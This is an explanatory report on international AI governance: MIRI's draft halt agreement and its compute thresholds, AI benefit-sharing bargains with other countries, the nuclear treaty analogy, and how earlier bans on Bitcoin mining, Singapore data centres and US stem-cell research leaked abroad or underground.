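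Plan A leaves the world's chips in existence. A stricter version would dismantle the chip supply chain, so that a country that broke the agreement would need years to rebuild it, but this would also make cheating more rewarding. A hidden project with 100,000 chips gives a country little advantage if its rivals have millions, but could give it a large one if they have none.

Plan A is written as a story, so its authors had to work out what happens next, which most policy papers avoid. They also got to decide how Beijing responds. The story is therefore a useful test of whether a ten-year delay is coherent, but much weaker evidence of whether either government would agree to one. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, has published his guesses about how likely various futures are. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo became considerably more optimistic after the July petition.

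### MIRI's draft agreement to halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety. The statement doesn't specify who would decide when those conditions had been met. MIRI's draft, from the following month, is an attempt to design such a prohibition.

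The case for a halt rests on the premise that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe" (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). Scher and colleagues add that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They want to postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they say could take decades.

The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of an Executive Council that governs it. Other states with particular power over AI might join the council later, and as many countries as possible would join the agreement. The main limits concern training, measured in FLOP, the single arithmetic operations a computer carries out:

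| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so training a new model on that scale would be illegal. People could still use existing models.

Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the upper threshold:

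10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 4 years

The limit on chips is strict enough to prevent one small hidden group from training a banned model in a reasonable time, but such a group could reach the lower threshold, above which runs need approval, in two weeks.

The most controversial part of the proposal is its ban on some research. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the computation that the upper threshold allows, but if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a developer could build its equivalent within the limit after about 15 months. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, 100 times the limit, would fit under it after a little more than four years. A single advance can also bring a large jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold. They admit that restricting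 research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the thresholds meaningful. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research they would restrict, and they would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join. Amodei, by contrast, wants to keep such controls on China, the country whose agreement matters most. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members could move from diplomacy and sanctions to "other means" of disrupting the effort, which presumably include sabotage and perhaps force.

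Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that inspections might expose secrets. They concede that the political will doesn't exist, so they also propose building up to the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency measures.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is getting out of date, as they partly foresaw. They wanted to stop before anyone trained a system that could substantially automate AI research, because governments would otherwise have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Their framework focuses on training. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development by August 2026. If that comes close to what they meant by substantial automation, an agreement signed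 now would also need the more invasive controls on running models that they hoped to avoid.

### Slow talks and uniform rules

The *International AI Safety Report* lists lost sovereignty, less room for experiment and slow negotiation among the drawbacks of international coordination. Slowness looks like the most serious. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months to come into force after states began signing it, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years. Neither figure includes the time spent on negotiation, and both are longer than the 6 to 12 months ahead that Amodei is worried about.

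Supporters can reply that this is a reason to start early, which is what the petition's signatories want. Another answer is to involve fewer countries in decisions, and Scher and colleagues limit how many parties must approve a change so that the agreement can keep up with the technology. But the fewer states decide, the more sovereignty the others lose. A small country might accept that loss if it expected to suffer from an AI disaster whether or not it joined. Staying outside would preserve its right to make its own rules, but wouldn't protect it from what others build.

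Losing the chance to experiment matters because nobody yet knows which rules work. If every country adopts the same poor test, nobody can learn from a country that did things differently. One solution is a common minimum that any country may exceed. Amodei wants this within the United States, where a federal law would set the minimum and states could pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. However, a common minimum would let countries test only stricter rules, so they could never find out that a looser one would have been enough.

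### A few people in charge

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta fear that concentrated control of AI would weaken America and empower a small group of gatekeepers, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Both have a commercial interest in the widest possible use of AI, but their worry is reasonable. A body that can track every large group of chips and question researchers about their work could do a lot of harm if the wrong people controlled it.

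Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they consider the present course worse. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Governments could limit the dangers of monitoring by defining the inspectors' powers narrowly and making their work transparent.

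This answer is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence within a few years. If superintelligence is decades away or impossible, the agreement would create a powerful surveillance system to prevent something that wasn't going to happen, and that system might be hard to abolish. The objection is much weaker against the milder proposals. Under Amodei's plan, an embedded evaluator can observe and report but can't order anyone to stop.

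### Whether the companies mean it

Trent thinks Amodei's slower frontier "functions like a moat", protecting the companies already ahead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic made its earlier appeal in June, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

Some of the evidence counts against a purely selfish motive. Amodei opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with a federal safety law, and a company that wanted regulation as a shield would probably ask for that. Tests that apply only to the most capable models would also cost Anthropic more than a start-up. A common pace, however, would favour the current leaders, because they would stay ahead if everyone could advance only at the same rate. Amodei writes that pacing would give developers time for safety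 work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that held back the leaders while others caught up would meet Trent's objection, but the leaders would be unlikely to support it. MIRI's halt would not protect their commercial advantage, since it would ruin much of the industry's business.

Companies are also accused of asking governments for a stop they could make themselves. Most of them have asked only for a slower pace or the option of one, and they would lose ground by going first. But a leading lab can stop for a while despite the competition if it is worried enough. According to Mowshowitz, Altman said that OpenAI had at least partly halted its work to deal with the problems behind the Hugging Face attack. The companies could also make the conditional promise that the San Francisco marchers wanted. It wouldn't bind them until every other major lab had credibly agreed to pause,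 so a chief executive who refused to make it would have to give a reason other than competition.

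## The case for sharing access and benefits with other countries

A pause by the United States and China would last longer if other countries joined it, and Scher and colleagues expect the two to have enough influence to bring in nearly all of them. Some of that influence would be pressure, such as refusing to sell chips to countries that stay out. But a government that joined because it gained from the deal would have less reason to cheat than one that gave in to threats.

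Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, examine how leading states could share the gains from AI with other countries. (They work at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several other institutions.) People who call for benefit sharing usually want economic growth in poorer countries, more control for those countries over the technology they use, or support for a leading state's foreign policy. The first two aims benefit the recipients, while the third is the reason a leading state might agree to share. There are therefore two arguments for sharing, one based on fairness and one on a bargain, and they favour different countries.

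### Fairness

Every country is exposed to the dangers of frontier AI, but most of the profits go to a few. Poorer countries would have fewer resources to respond to an engineered pathogen. Nearly 700 million people already live in extreme poverty, and some countries could end up worse off than before AI, because systems that replace workers would remove the advantage that cheap labour gives them in world trade.

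Markets spread AI without any help, but they leave many people out. When Dennis and colleagues wrote in early 2025, the leading chatbots were available in most countries, prices were falling quickly, and most of the world could download models close to the frontier for free. But a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which over a year is at least 20% of the average income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet access. Markets also spread the product more than the profits. A clinic in Malawi may get a useful medical assistant, but Malawi can't tax most of the earnings of the company that makes it.

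Fairness is a reason to share AI access and benefits with the countries that need them most, whether or not those countries could ever build frontier AI. But fairness doesn't appeal to the leading states' self-interest, and rich countries have a poor record on generosity. The United Nations has long asked them to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target.

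### The bargain

A leading state can share AI's benefits out of self-interest, as part of a bargain. It offers another state a share, and in return that state gives up its own attempt to build frontier AI or accepts safety rules it would otherwise avoid.

Suppose a country thinks it has a 5% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and that trying would cost 3. Its outside option, meaning what it can expect without a deal, is worth

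0.05 × 100 − 3 = 2

A promised share worth 4 looks twice as good. But if the country puts the chance that the leader will keep its promise at p, the offer is worth only 4p, so the country should accept only if

4p > 2, which means p > 50%

The numbers are invented and leave out the danger that another competitor adds for everyone, including the country itself. Raising the offer to 10 would reduce the required trust to 20%. But keeping a larger promise means giving up more, so the country might trust it less.

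A country with a 1% chance at the same prize would expect to lose 2 by trying (0.01 × 100 − 3). It therefore won't try, and the leader has no reason to offer it benefits in exchange for holding back. The bargain favours countries like France or South Korea, which could plausibly do something the leaders want to prevent. It offers Malawi very little unless Malawi can provide something else, such as a site for data centres that would otherwise escape the rules.

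Handing over part of the share in advance doesn't solve the problem of trust. Suppose the leader hands over half of the share, worth 2, on the day the country signs. The country can still launch its own attempt, which is worth another 2. Unless it is certain to receive the second half of the share, that half is worth less than 2, so the country would do better to keep the first half and break the deal. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) warns that under a badly designed scheme, a recipient could likewise leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights.

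Sharing a little of the benefits every year works better, because each side can stop if the other does. But the country becomes less able to restart its own programme as its engineers leave and the frontier advances. If its chance of success falls from 5% to 3%, the attempt is worth nothing (0.03 × 100 − 3 = 0), and the leader can cut the share from 4 to almost nothing without the country leaving the agreement. Dennis and colleagues describe the political version of this, in which a state comes to rely on foreign AI for its economy and public services and then has to adopt policies it dislikes to keep them running. A careful government would therefore want to keep some capability in reserve even within an agreement, although the other members would then trust it less.

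American policy gives other countries reason to doubt long-term promises. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a "diffusion rule" that sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips. By May the Trump administration was repealing it, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) was recommending revised tiers that would treat India, Israel and Poland better. The US government's June 2026 order on foreign access to American models gave importers another reason to worry.

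The leading state could try to limit its own ability to coerce its partners. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. A system trained this way might refuse to help coerce a partner. But training sometimes fails to produce the behaviour developers intend, and foreign governments would need a way to check that the model in use is the one they were shown. A contract with penalties that a foreign court could enforce seems more reassuring for now, though few great powers accept such courts when the stakes are high.

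### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known bargain of this kind. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to exchange equipment, materials and information for that purpose as fully as possible, with regard for the needs of developing countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs projects that train people in member states.

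AI suits such a treaty better than nuclear technology does in one respect. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A small group of suppliers can more easily reward treaty members and refuse to supply everyone else.

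The nuclear comparison fails in more important ways. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to around 5%, while a bomb typically needs around 90%, so inspectors can measure the difference. No similar measurement separates a peaceful AI chip from a dangerous one, and O'Keefe concedes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Reactors also need new fuel, which a supplier can withhold, but a copied model keeps working as long as someone has the hardware to run it. A country without nuclear weapons can still have a modern economy and a strong conventional army. If superintelligence is as powerful as its believers expect, a country that gives up frontier AI could be giving up both, so its share of the benefits would have to be much larger than help with a few reactors.

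The nuclear record is mixed too. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. India had never signed the treaty, but the test still shows that a recipient can redirect peaceful assistance to weapons. Many states without nuclear weapons have also come to resent the treaty's permanent division between states that may have them and states that may not. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that critics expect a club of advanced AI states to cause a similar division. It also describes an argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. It isn't clear that the United States and China have reached that point with AI.

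### What a leading country could share

Access to models is the simplest thing to share, because a foreign hospital or ministry can send its requests to a model that stays in the provider's data centre. Governments could subsidise access, as donors subsidise vaccines for poorer countries. Or companies could charge less where incomes are lower, as Netflix and Microsoft already do, though customers in rich countries might then disguise their location to get the lower price. Official efforts have been tiny. The US Export-Import Bank, which helps foreigners buy American products, authorised nearly $8 million for AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

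Access to compute gives the recipient more freedom, because its developers can adapt models to local languages or train their own. Governments could create a shared pool of compute and allocate time on it, following the example of CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members pay jointly for equipment that none would build alone. Or they could pay for cloud credits, which are easier to adjust as needs change. Either way, chips are of little use in a place without engineers and reliable electricity.

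Countries that receive money can choose how to spend it. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, an AI company would commit in advance to donating part of any profits above an extremely high threshold. For example, a company that promised a fifth of its annual profits above $1 trillion would owe nothing today, but would owe $100 billion in a year when it earned $1.5 trillion. A company can make such a promise easily because it may never have to pay, but if payment does come due, it will have an enormous incentive to avoid it. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to a non-profit body. By early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investment. Dennis and colleagues think companies would be more likely to keep such promises if the promises were legally binding from the start.

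A public fund could instead buy shares in AI companies now and distribute the dividends abroad. If AI enriched those companies at everyone else's expense, the fund would grow too. It would also rely less on promises, because it would already own the shares. Somebody would still have to decide whether to divide the money equally among countries or among people, and whether to pay governments or individuals.

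Technical training is cheap by comparison. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes help for developing countries, modelled on the assistance that the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization already give. But trained people often leave. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were reported to have stayed there in 2022, so a training programme without good local jobs may mainly supply staff to American companies.

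A joint project would make other countries part-owners. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together with private companies, and eventually merge their separate projects. An ally with its own engineers inside the project would probably notice early if the United States planned to cut it off. But American companies would have to give up the most valuable part of their business, which none of them has offered to do.

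Chips for Peace combines several of these instruments. O'Keefe took the name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing nuclear technology. Members would regulate frontier AI on their own territory, and those that gain most from AI would share their gains with the rest. All members would keep chips and cloud services from outsiders who might undercut the rules. The sharing would compensate members for the burden of the rules, and a member that broke them would risk expulsion and the loss of its access to chips and cloud services. Belfield would add an international agency to certify each country's regulation, and only certified countries could import advanced chips. A register of individually numbered chips would help inspectors find missing ones.

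O'Keefe admits that nobody knows whether states could verify compliance at an acceptable cost, or whether they would regulate their own military projects as strictly as private companies. He builds the scheme around democracies and leaves open whether China could join. China's effort to make its own chips matters a lot because expulsion only threatens countries that can't buy from another supplier.

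A common limit on training would make most of this sharing cheaper, because chip owners who could no longer train larger models could still use their chips to run existing ones for customers such as a hospital in Nairobi.

### Whether sharing spreads the danger

Giving more countries access to frontier AI seems odd if it is dangerous enough to justify an international agreement. The strength of this objection depends on what those countries receive and what they would still have if they broke the agreement.

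| What the country receives | Can the provider withdraw it? | What the country keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, at once | Saved answers, which could help to train a copy |
| Rented compute abroad | Yes, at once | Any model it has already trained and downloaded |
| Chips on its own territory | Not easily | A data centre that can train models for years |
| Model weights | No | A permanent copy, with safeguards it can remove |
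| Money | Only future payments | Whatever it has bought |

Giving other countries access to a model as a service is much safer than giving them its weights. The provider can watch for misuse, limit how far customers modify the model's behaviour and close accounts. Dennis and colleagues call this structured access. Some danger remains, because a customer may hide what it is doing or train its own model on the answers. But a country that wants better hospitals or tax collection can use the model's answers without being able to remove its safeguards. CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States offer attractive AI applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier compute.

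Chips are harder to share safely, because those that run a model for hospitals can often train a new one. A data centre with 10,000 H100s working at half speed could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about 230 days:

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁷ seconds

Belfield noted in 2024 that 10²⁶ had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny. Cloud providers could check what kind of work their customers run. Future chips might have built-in limits, but nobody has shown that these would stop a government that physically controls the hardware.

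Sharing could also intensify a race. If a country receives technology that brings it close to the leaders, it may decide that it can win. In the earlier example, help that raised its chance of winning from 5% to 8% would raise its outside option from 2 to 5, which is more than the share it was offered for staying out. Cheap medicines, defensive software and working public services have less of this effect, if any.

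Defensive tools are probably the easiest to share first, because the provider benefits too. A country with secure computers is a less useful base for attacks on others, and one that detects an epidemic early protects its neighbours. The United States already shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions.

The safest things to share are those a provider can take back, which gives recipients good reason to distrust them. Model weights and chips are harder to take back, so sharing them makes a promise of access credible, but it also spreads the danger. A publicly held fund of company shares avoids part of this conflict because it is harder to revoke than an account and can't itself be used to train a model. But the country where the shares are held could freeze them, as Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022. A government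 that has to depend on an AI service can at least buy from several providers and keep an older model of its own for emergencies.

### What middle powers can do for themselves

Many governments would rather not wait for an offer. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies open to them:

- Specialise in something the leaders need, as the Netherlands does with its lithography machines.
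- Align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has done with the United States in return for chips and models.
- Share infrastructure and bargaining power with similar countries, as the EU tries to do.
- Hedge by combining American, Chinese and domestic products and keeping the ability to switch, which is roughly Japan's approach.

Each of these strategies has drawbacks. A country that specializes may lose its best company to a foreign buyer, as Britain did when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Aligning with a superpower brings the best technology soonest, but Chatham House calls it a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to supply it. Large groups of countries are slow to agree. Hedging takes expertise that many countries don't have, and it may make every supplier suspicious.

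"Sovereign AI" is the usual name for government-backed efforts to gain more control over AI at home. CNAS counts 185 such projects, of which 59% involve infrastructure and 32% models. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, although the totals include both announced plans and money governments have already spent. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion. The University of Cape Town's project to give African researchers shared computing power has about $4.2 million and a goal of serving 300 users by its third year.

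Most of these projects are only partly independent. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so roughly half of all the projects openly rely on American technology. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects. A national data centre protects a government if a foreign cloud company closes its account, but the data centre still needs new chips every few years. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since April, which may be the start of a change.

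*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers pool their resources to build frontier models. It argues that these countries otherwise face a choice between dependency, if they adopt American or Chinese systems, and weakness, if they don't. It cites CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. It also finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

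That last figure is less encouraging than it seems, because it includes people who left long ago for American laboratories. Compute is a bigger problem, since Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of it. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses. Abecassis and colleagues think pooled compute could still produce a frontier model in the next few years, but concede that keeping up afterwards would probably require much more investment.

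Smaller forms of cooperation look more realistic. The Canadian developer Cohere and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha have a deal to combine resources (Fortune, 2026). In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) favours small partnerships between countries with complementary strengths. Brookings suggests that countries pool whatever needs scale while each keeps control of how it uses AI. It also suggests concentrating on areas where reliability matters more than cost, such as transport and health care. Leicht thinks middle powers should buy frontier AI through several overlapping import deals and build only less advanced models themselves.

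Leicht's advice fits the evidence on compute best. But a joint project could be valuable to its members even if it never caught up with the leaders, because a credible attempt would improve the members' alternative to a deal, and the leaders would have to offer more to stop it. The project would also add a competitor to the race, so anyone who wants a common pace has a reason to make that offer early.

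### Competing offers from Washington and Beijing

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that sharing serves American strategic interests. The United States lacks the power supply and political support to build all the data centres it wants, so they propose a loose coalition of democracies in which allies contribute land, electricity, capital and industrial skills. In return, members would get preferential access to advanced chips, perhaps on terms negotiated with Washington. They would also gain influence from hosting data centres, because even a country with a small share of the world's compute could do some damage by threatening to switch it off, much as an oil producer can by threatening to cut supply.

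Amodei proposes a similar plan that also puts pressure on countries outside the coalition. Members would share chips freely and deny them to adversaries, and the coalition would grow by making it more attractive to join and less attractive to stay out. He also wants the coalition to help developing countries, for instance through common approval rules that bring them AI-designed medicines sooner, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join.

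Both plans are bargains that reward countries with something to contribute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that countries offering real value will have the most influence. A poor country without spare electricity or capital would have to rely on whatever members choose to give it. O'Keefe proposes letting likely recipients shape the benefit-sharing terms from the start. This would slow negotiations, but it might prevent members from offering things the recipients don't want.

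China addresses poorer countries more directly. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 names "shared benefits" as one of three fundamental principles and includes help with infrastructure and access to Chinese AI products. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China can offer capable open-weight models and training for engineers, but it has few advanced chips to spare. It could also benefit from sharing, since countries that build on Chinese models may become customers and diplomatic supporters. The US government hopes to gain the same from exporting American models.

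Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that the rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who receives AI's benefits. Two suppliers competing for recipients' support will probably offer them better terms than one would. But the rivalry is a problem for safety, because a government that dislikes an American demand for inspections can download a Chinese model instead. O'Keefe also expects Chinese technological aid to come with fewer conditions. Sharing can secure compliance with safety rules only if the main suppliers ask for roughly the same rules, so Washington and Beijing need to reach at least some agreement before a bargain with the rest of the world can work.

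## What earlier national bans drove underground or abroad

A country that stays outside a safety agreement might attract the laboratories and investors that the members' rules drive out. People have argued for a quarter century about how much dangerous work would escape a ban this way. Most of the evidence comes from bans on things other than AI.

### An argument older than modern AI

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment" in a 2000 essay in Wired, by which he meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and even stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because each might produce things that copy themselves. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. Joy expected compliance to be hard to check because these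 technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, don't divide clearly into commercial and military uses.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that abandoning broad areas of technology "will only push these technologies underground", where neither ethics nor regulation would restrain them. The least responsible people, such as terrorists, would then be the only ones with the expertise. He repeated the argument in a 2005 book and also applied it to advanced AI.

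Kurzweil objected to broad bans but accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the wild, and in his book he allowed for short, well-defined moratoriums. In his reply to Joy, he made the fairly plausible prediction that a broad ban would drive a field underground, but he gave no example of a ban that had done so.

Joy's own example turned out badly in one respect, since the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and secretly expanded its programme. But this was cheating by a rival rather than displaced activity, because Soviet scientists were doing their own work and hadn't taken over work that the United States had stopped.

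In 2023 Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, applied the argument to a pause in AI development. She expected any realistic pause to cover some Western countries but not the whole world, and she described several ways around it. Illegal labs in the pausing countries could train models remotely on foreign hardware. The researchers who cared least about safety could join foreign labs, perhaps without leaving home. She also expected other governments to try to attract AI investment while they had the chance, and enforcement to get harder as hardware became cheaper.

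Belrose assumed that progress outside the pause would continue at a somewhat reduced pace, so she wasn't claiming that all the work would move. She worried more about who would be doing it.

### Putting a number on leakage

Leakage is a fraction:

leakage = (activity that reappears abroad or in secret) ÷ (activity stopped at home)

Suppose a rule bans 30 units of some activity, but six reappear abroad and three continue in secret at home. Leakage is 9 ÷ 30 = 30%, and the world total falls by 21 units.

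A ban can change which country leads even when this little of the activity moves underground or abroad. If the country started with 60 units and its only rival with 40, the country now has 33, counting the secret work, and the rival has 46. The world does about a fifth less of the activity, which should reassure people who mainly fear accidents but not those who mainly fear the rival.

The displaced work may also be more dangerous than it was before, as Belrose expects. If each displaced unit does k times as much harm, the rule reduces total harm only as long as

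leakage × k < 1

At 30% leakage, the displaced work would have to be more than three times as harmful to cancel the benefit, but at 90%, a little over 1.1 times as harmful would be enough. Her worry about reckless labs therefore matters most when leakage is high.

Leakage is hard to measure because activity abroad often grows anyway, and only the growth that the rule caused should count. The fraction of activity that leaks is also a poor guide when a single success would be a disaster. If one secret laboratory could build an uncontrollable superintelligence, stopping 99% of the others would mostly delay the disaster.

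### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining is the closest parallel to a limit on AI compute, because miners also fill buildings with specialised chips and use a lot of electricity. The chips guess solutions to a mathematical puzzle, and the first miner to find one earns new coins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second, and an exahash is a billion billion guesses.

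The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where mining happens from location data supplied by a few mining pools, groups of miners who combine their machines and share the reward. Its data cover roughly a third of the world's hashrate. Miners can disguise their location, but the world total is much harder to fake because it is calculated from how quickly the network solves its puzzles.

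China's share of bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*. The government's crackdown then cut the world's hashrate by 38% in June. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, takes the size of the fall as a sign that Chinese miners all stopped at about the same time. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) also finds that the drop in the world total closely matches China's reported share, so many machines really did shut down.

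They didn't stay dark for long. The table gives Cambridge's estimates of each country's share.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

*The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of processors crossing the border, and even the smallest Kazakh mining firms getting repeated calls from owners who wanted to relocate. Other owners sold their machines to Kazakh buyers through dealers and Telegram channels.

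China's ban disrupted global mining for about half a year. The world's hashrate hit bottom on 27 June and had almost fully recovered by the end of December, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). It set a record in February.

Cambridge doesn't calculate a leakage rate, but its figures allow a rough one. China had 71 exahashes per second in May 2021, as *The Great Mining Migration* (2021) reports, and the rest of the world had about 90. By January 2022 miners in China were running about 40 in defiance of the ban, and the rest of the world had about 148, an increase of 58. If the ban caused all of that increase, leakage was

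(40 + 58) ÷ 71 = 138%

This is too high to be pure displacement. Mining abroad was already expanding, and American hashrate had grown by two thirds between January and June. If other countries would have grown by a third without the ban, 30 of the 58 exahashes don't count as leakage, and the rate is 96%. If the ban caused none of the foreign growth, which seems unlikely given the trucks, the secret mining alone puts leakage at 56%. Even that figure is uncertain, because some of the 40 exahashes mined in secret may have come from newly bought machines. Leakage was probably well above half and may have been close to complete.

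### The miners who stayed

China's reported hashrate rose from zero in August 2021 to 30 exahashes in September. The Cambridge researchers doubt that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. They think it more likely that many miners never stopped for long, but hid behind foreign internet addresses until they felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. Consistent with this, the combined hashrate of other countries fell by about 14 exahashes between August and September while the world total rose, so roughly half of China's apparent comeback may have been a correction of false locations. The August data had made the ban look completely effective.

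Underground miners mostly used small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid. Many were still mining four years after the 2021 ban. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, from November 2025, put China's share of bitcoin mining at 14%. It quoted a miner in Xinjiang who said that much of the region's energy can't be sent elsewhere, so people use it for mining. Local governments had also built more data centres than they needed. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024.

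*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) gives the latest estimate of China's share of global hashrate as 12.2%, or 115 exahashes per second. That hashrate is higher than China's in the month before the crackdown, although newer machines make more guesses for the same electricity. The United States has 36.7%. China's ban did not end mining there, but it helped the United States take the lead.

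The displaced mining was also dirtier. Fortune (2022) reports research that found the renewable share of Bitcoin's energy fell from 42% in 2020 to 25% in August 2021 because miners lost access to Chinese hydropower. They burned less coal than before, but the coal in their new locations was so much worse that it produced more carbon dioxide. This would have been hard to predict. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) describes a forecast by Sang and colleagues in which a Chinese ban would cut emissions by 0.2% if miners spread out in proportion to each country's existing share, but raise them by 4.4% if miners went wherever energy and shipping costs made mining most profitable.

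The ban may still have served Beijing's stated aims of financial stability and energy conservation, because mining in Texas doesn't threaten either one in China. But a country that limits AI because it fears a global catastrophe remains exposed to that risk when the work moves abroad.

### Data centres in Singapore and stem cells in America

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they were using a growing share of the country's electricity. It began accepting applications again in 2022, but only for limited capacity. Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, where land and power were cheaper. Johor had around 10 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2021 and well over 1,000 by 2024, including sites that companies were still building or planning.

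The new data centre capacity in Johor is probably much larger than anything Singapore's pause stopped. But Johor would have grown without the pause, since the AI boom began just as Singapore was reopening, and nobody can say how many of Johor's data centres would otherwise have been built in Singapore. The pause probably influenced where companies first built more than it added to demand. Once Johor had power lines, contractors and a few large customers, the next company had a good reason to build there too.

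American policy on stem cells was milder than a ban. Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any kind of tissue, and making a new line of them meant destroying an embryo. In August 2001 the US government decided to pay for research on existing lines but not on new ones. Companies, charities and individual states could still fund research on new lines.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect with publication data and a method called difference-in-differences:

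effect = (change where the policy applied) − (change where it didn't)

If American output rises by 20% after a policy and comparable output elsewhere rises by 50%, the estimated effect is a loss of 30 percentage points, even though American output grew. The method works only if the two groups would have followed similar paths without the policy. It suits this case fairly well because, as Furman and colleagues point out, nobody had anticipated the form the policy took. But the policy also brought the field its first federal money, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the restriction from those of the support.

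American research on these cells was 35 to 40% below the level expected from the comparison, according to ITIF (2012), a Washington think tank. After 2003, much of the work came from researchers at elite American institutions and from Americans with foreign partners.

The 35 to 40% shortfall measures how much research the policy stopped at home. A leakage rate would divide the amount of work that moved abroad by that loss. Some of the work reappeared abroad because the policy encouraged independent research in countries without similar restrictions. Joint projects are harder to classify because only part of the work may move, for example if an American supplies the ideas and a British colleague handles the cells that the US government won't fund.

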